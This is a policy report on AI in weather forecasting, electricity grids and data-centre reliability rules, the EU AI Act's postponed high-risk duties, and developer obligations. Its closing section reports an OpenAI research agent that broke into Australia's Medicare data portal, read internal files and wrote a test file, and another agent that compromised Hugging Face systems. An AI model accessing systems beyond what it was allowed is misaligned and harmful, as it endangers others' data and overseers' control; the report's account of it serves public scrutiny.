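The case for requiring physics-based models is strong at the global level. Most AI models start from an estimate of current weather a physics-based system helped to produce, so switching that system off would damage the AI forecasts too. The two kinds of model also make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to go wrong on the same events, so a second AI model may be a poor check on the first.

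Imposing this duty on every country would make little sense, because many weather services can't afford a supercomputer and already use forecasts from a few global centres. AI could give them detailed forecasts of their own, and Norway's weather service has helped Malawi's test this. A better rule would require a service to compare its AI forecasts with at least one physics-based forecast, which could come from ECMWF or the US. Rich countries would have to keep paying for physics-based models, even if AI forecasts are usually more accurate.

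### Private models and public observations

The NHC now gets some of its best guidance from Google, which has no legal duty to provide it. Google could change the model mid-season, charge for it or stop running it. Cangialosi and colleagues mention that some AI models weren't consistently available on time in 2025.

DeepMind reduced this risk in August by releasing the code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two models, including the one it used for hurricanes. An agency can run the released version on its own computers and keep it unchanged. But DeepMind was already showing forecasts from a newer experimental system in September, so the released version may fall behind. Governments that depend on a private model could sign a contract that guarantees notice of changes and service through the hurricane season. They could also build their own model, as ECMWF did. ECMWF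 stopped running outside models such as Aurora and FourCastNet when it upgraded its system in May.

Private models, in turn, depend on publicly funded data. Governments pay for most of the satellites, weather balloons and aircraft that measure the atmosphere, and for the archives that AI models learn from. The WMO's 2021 data policy commits members to share core weather data freely and without restriction, which helps companies build models and lets outsiders check them.

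A government might spend less on weather observations because AI forecasts are cheap, but the forecasts would become less accurate, and better AI couldn't fully make up for the missing data. NHC track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in force, and the agency believes this is because it collects extra data at those times, including from aircraft that fly into the storm. In 2025 the National Weather Service reduced balloon launches at several sites because it was short of staff.

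### Translating warnings and advising on adaptation

General-purpose models have a smaller role in weather services, mainly in handling language. The National Weather Service's translation software from Lilt can turn a warning into Spanish much faster than a person can. But a small mistake, such as translating "hurricane warning" as "hurricane watch", could mean that a family doesn't leave in time. A watch means that hurricane conditions are possible, while a warning means that forecasters expect them.

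Weather warnings use a limited vocabulary, so this risk is fairly easy to control. An agency can approve one translation for each key term, block any translation that changes a number or place name, and have bilingual forecasters check a sample. It also needs a backup in case the translation service becomes unavailable. The National Weather Service stopped its automatic translations for several weeks in spring 2025 when its contract with Lilt lapsed.

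Generated images need checking too. In January 2026 a local National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast map, made with generative AI, that showed nonexistent towns in Idaho. The office removed it, but a forecaster who compared it with an ordinary map before posting it would have caught the mistake.

Some people also use AI for advice on adapting to climate change, such as when to plant or whether to raise a house above flood level. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used specialised AI models to forecast when the monsoon would arrive, and sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers. Researchers could test the models' forecasts against past monsoons. Researchers have built chatbots that answer questions using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. This makes it easier to check an answer's source, but the reports rarely cover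 a particular street or farm.

A homeowner may wait 30 years to learn whether a chatbot gave good advice about flood defences. Regulators generally don't approve such advice before people use it. Building codes, planning permission and engineers' licences can catch some mistakes when somebody builds a sea wall, but they don't protect a family that decides against one on a chatbot's advice.

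## AI and the electricity grid

Power companies use weather forecasts to predict how much electricity wind and solar farms will produce, so better AI forecasts can help them burn less coal and gas. But AI can also raise emissions, because the data centres that train and run models need a lot of electricity. Regulators' newest grid rules deal mainly with the data centres.

### AI in the control room

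Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. Operators decide in advance which power plants should be ready, and keep some in reserve in case their forecasts are wrong. Suppose an operator holds 900 megawatts (MW) of gas plants in reserve to cover errors in its solar forecast. If a better forecast lets it cover the same risk with 600 MW, it burns less fuel keeping plants on standby.

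The clearest measured benefits come from forecasting. In 2019 Britain's grid operator reported that a specialised machine-learning model had improved its day-ahead solar forecasts by a third. In the same year, Google said that another specialised model, which predicted the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead, had raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20%. That figure measures money rather than emissions, since buyers pay more for power promised in advance.

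AI also helps with planning. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google and the software company Tapestry to process applications from new power plants faster. General-purpose models mostly help staff find and summarise information. California's grid operator, for example, planned a pilot of generative AI software that reads reports of equipment outages. Such tools could save staff time, but it is much harder to show that they prevent blackouts or cut emissions.

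Control rooms have an advantage over clinics because an operator can simulate an AI tool's suggestion, such as switching off a line, with an ordinary physics-based model before acting on it. This works for advice given an hour ahead, but less well when there are only seconds to respond. Like weather models, demand forecasts can also be accurate on average but fail in a record heatwave.

US reliability standards apply whatever tools a grid operator uses. Certified staff must run the control room, and the operator must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and control changes to its most important computer systems. If it follows bad AI advice, the operator, not the tool's supplier, is responsible for the result.

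The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is working on more specific guidance. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a critical infrastructure version of its AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations use to identify and reduce the risks of AI. The framework is voluntary, which is probably adequate for a tool that summarises reports but is weak protection if AI starts operating equipment without a person's approval. The EU AI Act is stricter and lists AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk.

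### How fast data centres' demand is growing

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies. The yearly growth this implies is:

(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 15.6%

At that rate, data centres' electricity demand doubles in a little under five years. The IEA attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI facilities, or roughly 386 of the 515 extra TWh. Without the growth from AI facilities, data centres would use about 614 TWh in 2030, and their demand would grow by less than 5% a year.

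Even 1,000 TWh would be only about 3% of the world's electricity, but data centres are often close together. In northern Virginia, the largest cluster can draw more than 4,200 MW, according to slides by the utility Dominion, published with Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. POWER Magazine reports a forecast that peak demand on the PJM grid will rise by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, roughly 30,000 MW of it from data centres.

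Forecasts of data centres' share of US electricity in 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%, up from 4.4% in 2023, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, a law firm's guide (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). A utility that builds for 12% when demand reaches only 7% may leave its other customers paying for unused power lines.

### How Virginia lost 1,500 MW of demand

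Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but on 10 July 2024 they suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, explains the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within milliseconds, as it should. Many faults clear by themselves, for example when a branch falls off a line, so the equipment tried to reconnect three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits. During each short circuit, the voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

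| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Data centres protect their computers from such voltage dips by switching to batteries, and many switch back when the voltage recovers. But some had equipment that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, less than 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

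The line's equipment and the data centres' equipment both worked as their owners had set them up to, but the combination caused trouble that the grid's operators had not anticipated. A different counter setting might have prevented most of it. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would never have moved a site to backup power. Some sites would still have dropped off, because one type of backup system starts a diesel engine after a single dip and usually needs a person to switch it back.

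The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz because there was too much generation for the remaining demand, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC found no significant operating problems but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

All the lost demand came from data centres, but the review doesn't show how much of it was for AI. The same thing could have happened if the data centres had been doing other work, such as storing files. AI matters here mainly because it is making these clusters grow so quickly.

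### A larger repeat in 2026

On 22 July 2026 it happened again in the same area, and this time about 3,800 MW dropped off. A connection on another 230-kilovolt line had failed, apparently after overheating because of badly tightened bolts. PJM says that the first 2,970 MW left as data centres switched to backup power. Losing that demand pushed up the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 MW, to leave about a minute later. (The two figures add up to more than 3,800 MW, which is PJM's approximate total.)

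The second wave is more worrying because the data centres' first reaction to the fault triggered it. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed, and again there was no serious damage to reliability. But the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

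### The rules that followed

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, which used to disconnect during minor faults, and in 2019 it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them.

NERC also began with voluntary measures for data centres. It sent recommendations to grid companies in September 2025, and their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven "essential actions". These include collecting data centres' protection settings, studying how much demand could disappear at once, and installing fault recorders. Grid companies had to report by 3 August what they had done, but they faced no penalty for doing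 nothing, and the alert did not bind the data centres.

On 16 July, six days before the second event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes the three drafts as they stood in August:

- **CLO-001** covers connection and planning. Grid companies must study each new site, and its owner must supply data on how the site behaves during disturbances and what its computers are for. The data need updating at least every 13 months.
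- **CLO-002** covers daily operation. Data centres must follow the grid operator's instructions and keep a working line of communication with it.
- **CLO-003** covers fault recorders and the coordination of protection settings.

The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC filed its proposals with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and they need the commission's approval. Breaking a reliability standard can cost a company up to about $1.58 million per violation per day.

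This first set of standards does not require ride-through, although the lack of it caused both events. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. The delay is partly defensible, since a regulator needs to know how data centres' equipment behaves before it can set a sensible limit. But Texas's utility commission already approved ride-through rules in July, according to *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026). PJM is writing its own rules, and an early draft (PJM, 2026) would give sites that are already being planned or built until November 2027, or until a year after they open if that is later.

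The size threshold may be a second weakness. The drafts cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, whereas NERC's criteria in the spring started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. Wilson and colleagues report that the demand lost in 2024 was spread over 60 connection points, an average of about 25 MW each. One site can have several connection points, and some sites may have lost only part of their demand, so many sites could still exceed 50 MW. But a group of 40 MW sites with identical settings could cause the same problem without being covered by the standards.

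### Curtailment, connection and disclosure

Ride-through rules are meant for data centres that disconnect from the grid too suddenly. Governments also worry about having too little electricity for data centres and about who will pay for new power lines.

| | Texas curtailment law | Federal connection rules | EU energy disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent blackouts for other customers | Connect large users faster and allocate costs fairly | Show how much energy data centres use |
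| Who has the duty | Large users and their utilities | Six regional grid operators and the owners of their lines | Data centre owners and operators |
| Size covered | 75 MW and above | Each region sets its own definition | Computing equipment of 500 kilowatts and above |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2025 | Proposals before FERC | Annual reports since 2024 |

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It requires large electricity users that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets their utility cut their supply during a grid emergency in which other customers would lose power. Critical industrial sites are exempt.

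The case for curtailment is good because grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimated that the US could add 76,000 MW of new demand without building more power plants if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, equal to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate leaves out transmission bottlenecks, so the real figure for many places would be lower. Data centres also differ in how easily they can cut back. A company can pause training a model, but a hospital may need a chatbot or records system when the grid is short of power. Sites that switch to diesel generators relieve the grid but pollute the air nearby.

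Curtailment would not have prevented the Virginia events, in which demand fell too quickly. It could cause a similar problem if many sites disconnected at once. Texas therefore needs its ride-through rules as well.

The federal connection rules began with a proposal from the US energy secretary in October 2025 for users above 20 MW. According to FERC, it suggested that users willing to curtail their demand could get their connection studies within 60 days. Speed matters because developers in some regions wait as long as seven years, according to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Among other things, it wants faster studies, new services for flexible users, and protection against shifting the cost of new lines onto other customers.

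The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Interested parties have about a month to respond. The orders don't cover most of Texas, which has its own grid operator, and they leave household electricity prices to the states. Households could therefore pay more because electricity had become scarce, even if a data centre paid for its own power line.

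Offering data centers a faster grid connection if they agree to cut their power use when the grid is strained seems better than either measure alone, because it gives developers a reason to build sites that can do so. But faster connections could raise emissions if the extra electricity comes from gas.

Disclosure is the weakest of the three instruments, since a company can report enormous energy use without having to reduce it, but it is necessary for checking the other two. The EU requires larger data centres to report their electricity use, water use and share of renewable energy each year, and publishes the results in aggregate. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and authorities can request this documentation.

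Neither duty gives the public a running total of AI's electricity use. One building may run a chatbot, a bank's website and a film service, and a figure for training a model leaves out the energy later used to answer a billion questions. Under NERC's draft standards, data centres would report what their computers are used for, but to grid planners rather than the public. Governments could ask large sites to publish a yearly split of their electricity use between AI and other purposes, to help check the IEA's estimate that AI causes three-quarters of the growth.

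### Will AI save more emissions than it causes?

Technology companies often claim that AI will cut more emissions than it produces, and the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) offers some support. It estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could avoid about 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, mainly by making industry, transport and buildings more efficient. It projected that data centres would emit about 300 million tonnes that year, or 500 million if the sector grew faster.

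Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about emissions savings in *Green and intelligent*. They estimated that AI could cut emissions from electricity, road transport, and meat and dairy by 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035, compared with 400 to 1,600 million tonnes of emissions from AI itself. Part of the estimated cut depends on AI helping people to adopt electric cars and meat substitutes sooner.

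Dividing the emissions by the possible savings gives the share of the savings that must actually happen for AI to break even.

| Scenario for 2035 | Emissions (million tonnes) | Possible savings (million tonnes) | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, main projection | 300 | 1,400 | 21% |
| IEA, faster growth | 500 | 1,400 | 36% |
| Stern and colleagues, most favourable | 400 | 5,400 | 7% |
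| Stern and colleagues, least favourable | 1,600 | 3,200 | 50% |

AI could therefore prevent more emissions than it causes, even if most of the hoped-for savings never happen. But the savings are less certain than the electricity use. Data centres are already drawing electricity, while the savings depend on millions of factories, drivers and building managers changing what they do. The IEA presented wide adoption as a possibility rather than a forecast. Some savings may also lead to more consumption. If self-driving cars use less fuel per kilometre but draw people away from trains, total emissions could rise. AI can also make oil and gas cheaper to extract.

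AI's emissions also depend heavily on the source of its electricity. If gas plants supplied all 386 TWh of AI's extra demand in 2030, they would emit roughly 155 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at a typical 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Coal plants would emit more than twice as much, and new wind and solar farms would emit very little.

Sceptics also question the evidence for the savings. In February 2026, the energy researcher Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits on behalf of a group of environmental organisations. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence at all. Most of the claims concerned older, specialised kinds of AI rather than generative AI.

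That last finding is the most serious problem for the companies' argument. Much of the growth in demand comes from general-purpose models, while the best-measured savings on the grid come from specialised forecasting models that need far less computing. A power company can keep its solar forecasts whether or not anyone builds another data centre for chatbots, so those savings aren't a benefit of building one.

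## The EU AI Act and its postponed rules for high-risk uses

The EU AI Act covers hospitals, schools and power companies in a single law. It sorts AI systems mainly by use, and its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The duties for many of these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028.

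### Four products under the Act

The Act bans a few uses outright, such as inferring pupils' emotions at school without a medical or safety reason. It leaves most other systems alone or requires only transparency, for example that a chatbot's users know they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts, explain the two ways in which a system can be high-risk:

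- It is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product.
- Its use is on a list in the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

| Product | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software that diagnoses disease from scans | Yes, as a medical device that needs an outside check | 2 August 2028 |
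| Software that marks exams | Yes, as a listed use in education | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that spots faults in a power grid and supports decisions to shut parts of it down | Yes, if the state has designated the operator as critical | 2 December 2027 |
| A model that forecasts storms | No | Never, unless the law changes |

EU device law requires notified bodies to check most software that informs a diagnosis. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that governments authorise to assess products. Most diagnostic AI is therefore high-risk under the AI Act.

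Exam marking is also a fairly clear case. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes any tool that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final result. This applies even if a teacher approves each grade, because the software's purpose stays the same. But a listed system can be exempt from the duties if it only does a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given. Three other kinds of minor task qualify, including preparing for an assessment that a person then carries out. None of these exceptions apply to a system that profiles people.

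The electricity examples are harder to follow. The European Commission counts software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. It doesn't count software that warns the control room of a coming outage, because the warning is only one precaution among several. Both products give information to a human operator, so two suppliers could sell very similar software and classify it differently. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the test as whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity.

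The same draft excludes software that forecasts grid imbalances, although it says a faulty forecast could disrupt the electricity supply. A court might disagree, because the Act's definition of safety components includes those whose failure endangers people's health or safety.

Weather forecasting isn't on the list of high-risk uses, even though a wrong storm forecast can kill many people. The Commission can add uses only within the eight listed areas, so covering weather services would probably require a new law. The omission is less serious because weather services can check their forecasts every day. A weather model could still become high-risk if used for something else. The Commission counts AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, so a water company that adapted a rainfall model for this purpose might have to meet the full duties.

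### What a high-risk system must do

The Act puts most duties on the supplier, which it calls the "provider". The supplier of an exam marker would have to:

- assess the product's risks and reduce them throughout its life;
- use relevant data that represent the pupils whose work it will mark;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic record-keeping;
- give schools clear instructions, and design the product so that staff can oversee and overrule it;
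- make it suitably accurate, reliable and secure;
- register it in an EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

The school, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the software and tell pupils that AI is helping to decide their grades.

An outside body doesn't usually check systems on the list, except for some that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The supplier of an exam-marking system assesses its own product and declares that it complies, so a school in the EU would rely on the supplier's own assessment, much as a school in England does. In the EU, though, breaking the Act's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

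### When a school turns a chatbot into an examiner

A school that tells a general chatbot to mark its final-year essays gives the chatbot a new purpose. If the chatbot wasn't already high-risk, the school takes on the supplier's duties. It would then have to document a product it didn't build and assess data it has never seen.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, requires the original supplier to help in such cases by providing enough technical documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

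Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that its supplier presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many suppliers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment and public sector decisions in their marketing.

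So if the chatbot's supplier advertises it to schools for marking, the supplier probably already has the high-risk duties. If the supplier consistently rules out marking, the school bears the duties alone and can't demand the supplier's help. Few schools could manage that, so schools would do better to buy a product made for marking.

A supplier that builds such a product on another company's model is in a better position. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the model's developer will provide, and either can be fined if they don't. The FDA's proposed master file has a similar purpose but would be voluntary. Since August 2025, the developer has also had duties for the model itself.

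Two similar AI exam-marking tools could also have different supervisors. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, would supervise a tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that an independent company built on the same model. National authorities supervise AI medical devices in both cases.

### Judging people and helping them

The Act's education rules mostly cover AI that institutions use to judge pupils, including AI that decides admissions, evaluates learning, places pupils at a level or monitors tests for cheating. AI that pupils use to learn is mostly outside them. The European Commission leaves out language apps that pupils choose to use, tools that correct pronunciation or reading, and learning companions for pupils with dyslexia or autism.

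A single feature can make an AI tutor high-risk. A tutor that gives hints and shows its feedback only to the pupil isn't high-risk, but it becomes so if it also writes progress reports that the teacher uses to decide end-of-year grades. The supplier could avoid the high-risk duties by removing the reports, even if the tutor still gave pupils complete answers and taught them little.

A reasonable argument for this distinction is that a pupil can close a bad language app but can't refuse to have an exam marked by software, and may never learn that it made a mistake. A rule covering everything pupils use might also burden harmless products such as spell-checkers. But pupils can't always tell when AI is harming their learning, as the Turkish trial showed. The Commission could add AI tutors to the list, since education is one of the eight areas, but it would have to show that they are at least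 as risky as the uses already on it.

For now, AI tutors fall mainly under guidance and the Act's general rules, which include transparency requirements and a ban on harmful manipulation. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes ethical guidelines that give teachers questions to ask about human oversight, privacy and safety. The guidelines may help a careful teacher choose a product, but they don't require suppliers to test whether pupils learn from it.

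Patients face a similar gap. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which covers software that tells hospital staff who needs a doctor first. A patient at home may ask a chatbot for much the same judgement, such as whether chest pain can wait until morning, but the chatbot is high-risk on that ground only if its supplier intends it for emergency triage. It could also be high-risk as a medical device, but device law also depends heavily on what the supplier says the product is for.

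The Commission's view of disclaimers could narrow this gap. A company that encourages people to bring their symptoms to its chatbot would struggle to rely on a disclaimer that it isn't for diagnosis. But the draft guidelines interpret the AI Act and don't settle whether the chatbot is a medical device. OpenAI left the EU out when it launched ChatGPT Health, though Europeans can ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

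Patients and pupils have no duties under the Act when they use AI privately, because its definition of a deployer, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes personal, non-professional use. This is sensible, since nobody should need a risk assessment to ask a health question. The supplier still has high-risk duties unless its product falls outside both routes into the high-risk category.

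### How the dates moved

The Act became law in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems are broad. For instance, it requires "appropriate" accuracy without specifying how to measure it for a system that marks exams. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. If a company follows one, its product is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, but the draft appeared only on 19 May.

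On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The law firm Cooley (2026) sets out the old and new dates:

| | Original date | New date | Delay |
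|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as exam marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

The Commission had wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the dates in December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council fixed those dates instead, hoping to make the timetable clearer and more predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026).

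Fixed dates let a supplier plan its testing and a school plan its purchases. Under the Commission's version, the supplier of an exam-marking system might have had only six months' notice. But the duties will now start even if the standards are unfinished, and they can't start sooner if the standards are ready early. The amending law tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time, but sets no penalty if the Commission is late again.

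### Was the delay justified?

Supporters of the delay argue that companies couldn't show they complied with duties that nobody had yet defined in detail. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the deal "pragmatic" because the Act can't work well without clear standards and guidance. A supplier might have spent heavily on its own tests before a later standard required different ones. In some countries, it also would have had no working authority to consult.

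This is a good argument, but some suppliers could have complied without harmonised standards, which are voluntary. The supplier of an exam-marking system could have tested it on a varied sample of scripts, recorded the errors and explained why it thought the results were good enough. That would have been more expensive and less certain than following a standard. The argument is stronger for products that need an outside check, because a notified body also has to know what to check and have the authority to check it.

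The case against the delay is that people are already using these systems. The extra 16 months include the whole 2026–27 school year, so software can mark that year's summer exams before the Act requires representative data or human oversight. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

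That suggestion deserved more attention, because a school doesn't need a technical standard to tell pupils that software marked their essays, or to name a teacher who can correct the result. The amending law postponed these duties along with the technical ones.

The delay may also reward slow work on standards. Companies that will have to follow the standards help write them, and they now know that a late standard can postpone a legal duty. Fixed dates reduce the incentive to delay, but only if companies believe them, and companies may be harder to convince now that lawmakers have changed the dates once.

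### Older systems may never face the duties

The delay also increases the number of systems that will be exempt from the duties. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union has clarified that the exemption applies to a type and model of system, rather than to each copy. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of an exam-marking system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to new schools in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. A rival that launches a similar product in January 2028 must meet them from the first sale.

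Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a date already in the original Act. This deadline should cover products for most state schools and public hospitals, but an unchanged product for private schools could stay exempt indefinitely.

A rule like this makes sense for a lift or an X-ray machine, which may stay the same for 20 years. Products built on general-purpose models change much more often, and the amending law doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, many products will lose their exemption when the developer retires the old model. Until then, suppliers have a reason to keep an outdated model, even if a newer one marks pupils' work more accurately. If replacing the model doesn't count, a supplier could change the most important part of its product and still avoid the duties. Counting it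 as a significant change seems better, because a new model can change which pupils get the wrong grade.

### Sandboxes that open late

The Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. Companies will be able to develop and test AI systems there before selling them. Unlike Utah's sandbox, the European ones are mainly meant to help companies meet the law rather than to suspend it.

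The sandboxes now have to open by August 2027, four months before the duties start for listed uses. A supplier could hardly design a trial, run it in schools and act on the results in that time. Developers of AI medical devices have a year, which is more realistic. The amending law also lets them test high-risk devices under real conditions outside a sandbox, as suppliers of listed systems already could. Device law still applies to those tests.

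The AI Office may open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The sandbox would suit a company that develops both a model and a product built on it. Most small suppliers build on someone else's model, so they will generally need a national sandbox.

### One device, two laws

An app that examines photographs of moles for skin cancer must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Device law requires its maker to show with clinical evidence that the app is safe and works as claimed. The AI Act adds duties aimed at the ways AI fails, such as checking whether the training data represent the patients who will use the app, since an app trained mostly on pale skin may miss cancers on dark skin.

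The amending law keeps both sets of duties but is meant to avoid duplicate work. The maker follows the procedure in device law, and the notified body checks compliance with the AI duties as part of the same assessment. Notified bodies already authorised for medical devices may do this if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The maker can also use a single quality management system to meet the requirements of both laws.

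The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it can limit for particular products. It may limit a duty only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. If device law already required equally good risk management, for example, the Commission could remove the AI Act's duplicate duty and keep its duty on training data.

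Industry critics want a simpler solution because, they say, two laws mean duplicate paperwork and higher costs, which could delay useful devices or keep them out of Europe. The amending law gave machinery makers much of what these critics want. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would treat medical devices similarly.

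Critics on the other side want the AI Act to keep applying directly to devices. They fear its protections would become weaker or arrive later if the EU had to rewrite them in device law. The amending law supports part of their argument. It describes the AI duties as complementing product law rather than duplicating it, and identifies bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI.

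For medical devices, the compromise seems better than moving them out of the Act. A single assessment can remove much of the duplication while keeping the duty to check who is missing from the training data. But the compromise leaves device makers little time, because they may not know which duties the Commission will limit until August 2027, and the rest apply a year later.

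## Duties of the companies that build the models

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The Australian government heard about the breach only in September.

Only duties on the developer could have made a difference, because the agent wasn't a medical device, a school product or a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. No supplier had sold it and no hospital had deployed it.

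### Twelve weeks from the breach to the email

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The dates below come from its article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | 0 |
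| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. According to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, one of OpenAI's agents had also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had reported that incident on 21 July. So when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, it already knew that its agents could compromise other organisations' systems. It still took another 29 days to tell Services Australia,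 and it did so by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

The government was slow too. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office.

*Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and file names. In an email, OpenAI added that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything, but Australian investigators were still working out the full extent of the agent's activity in late September.

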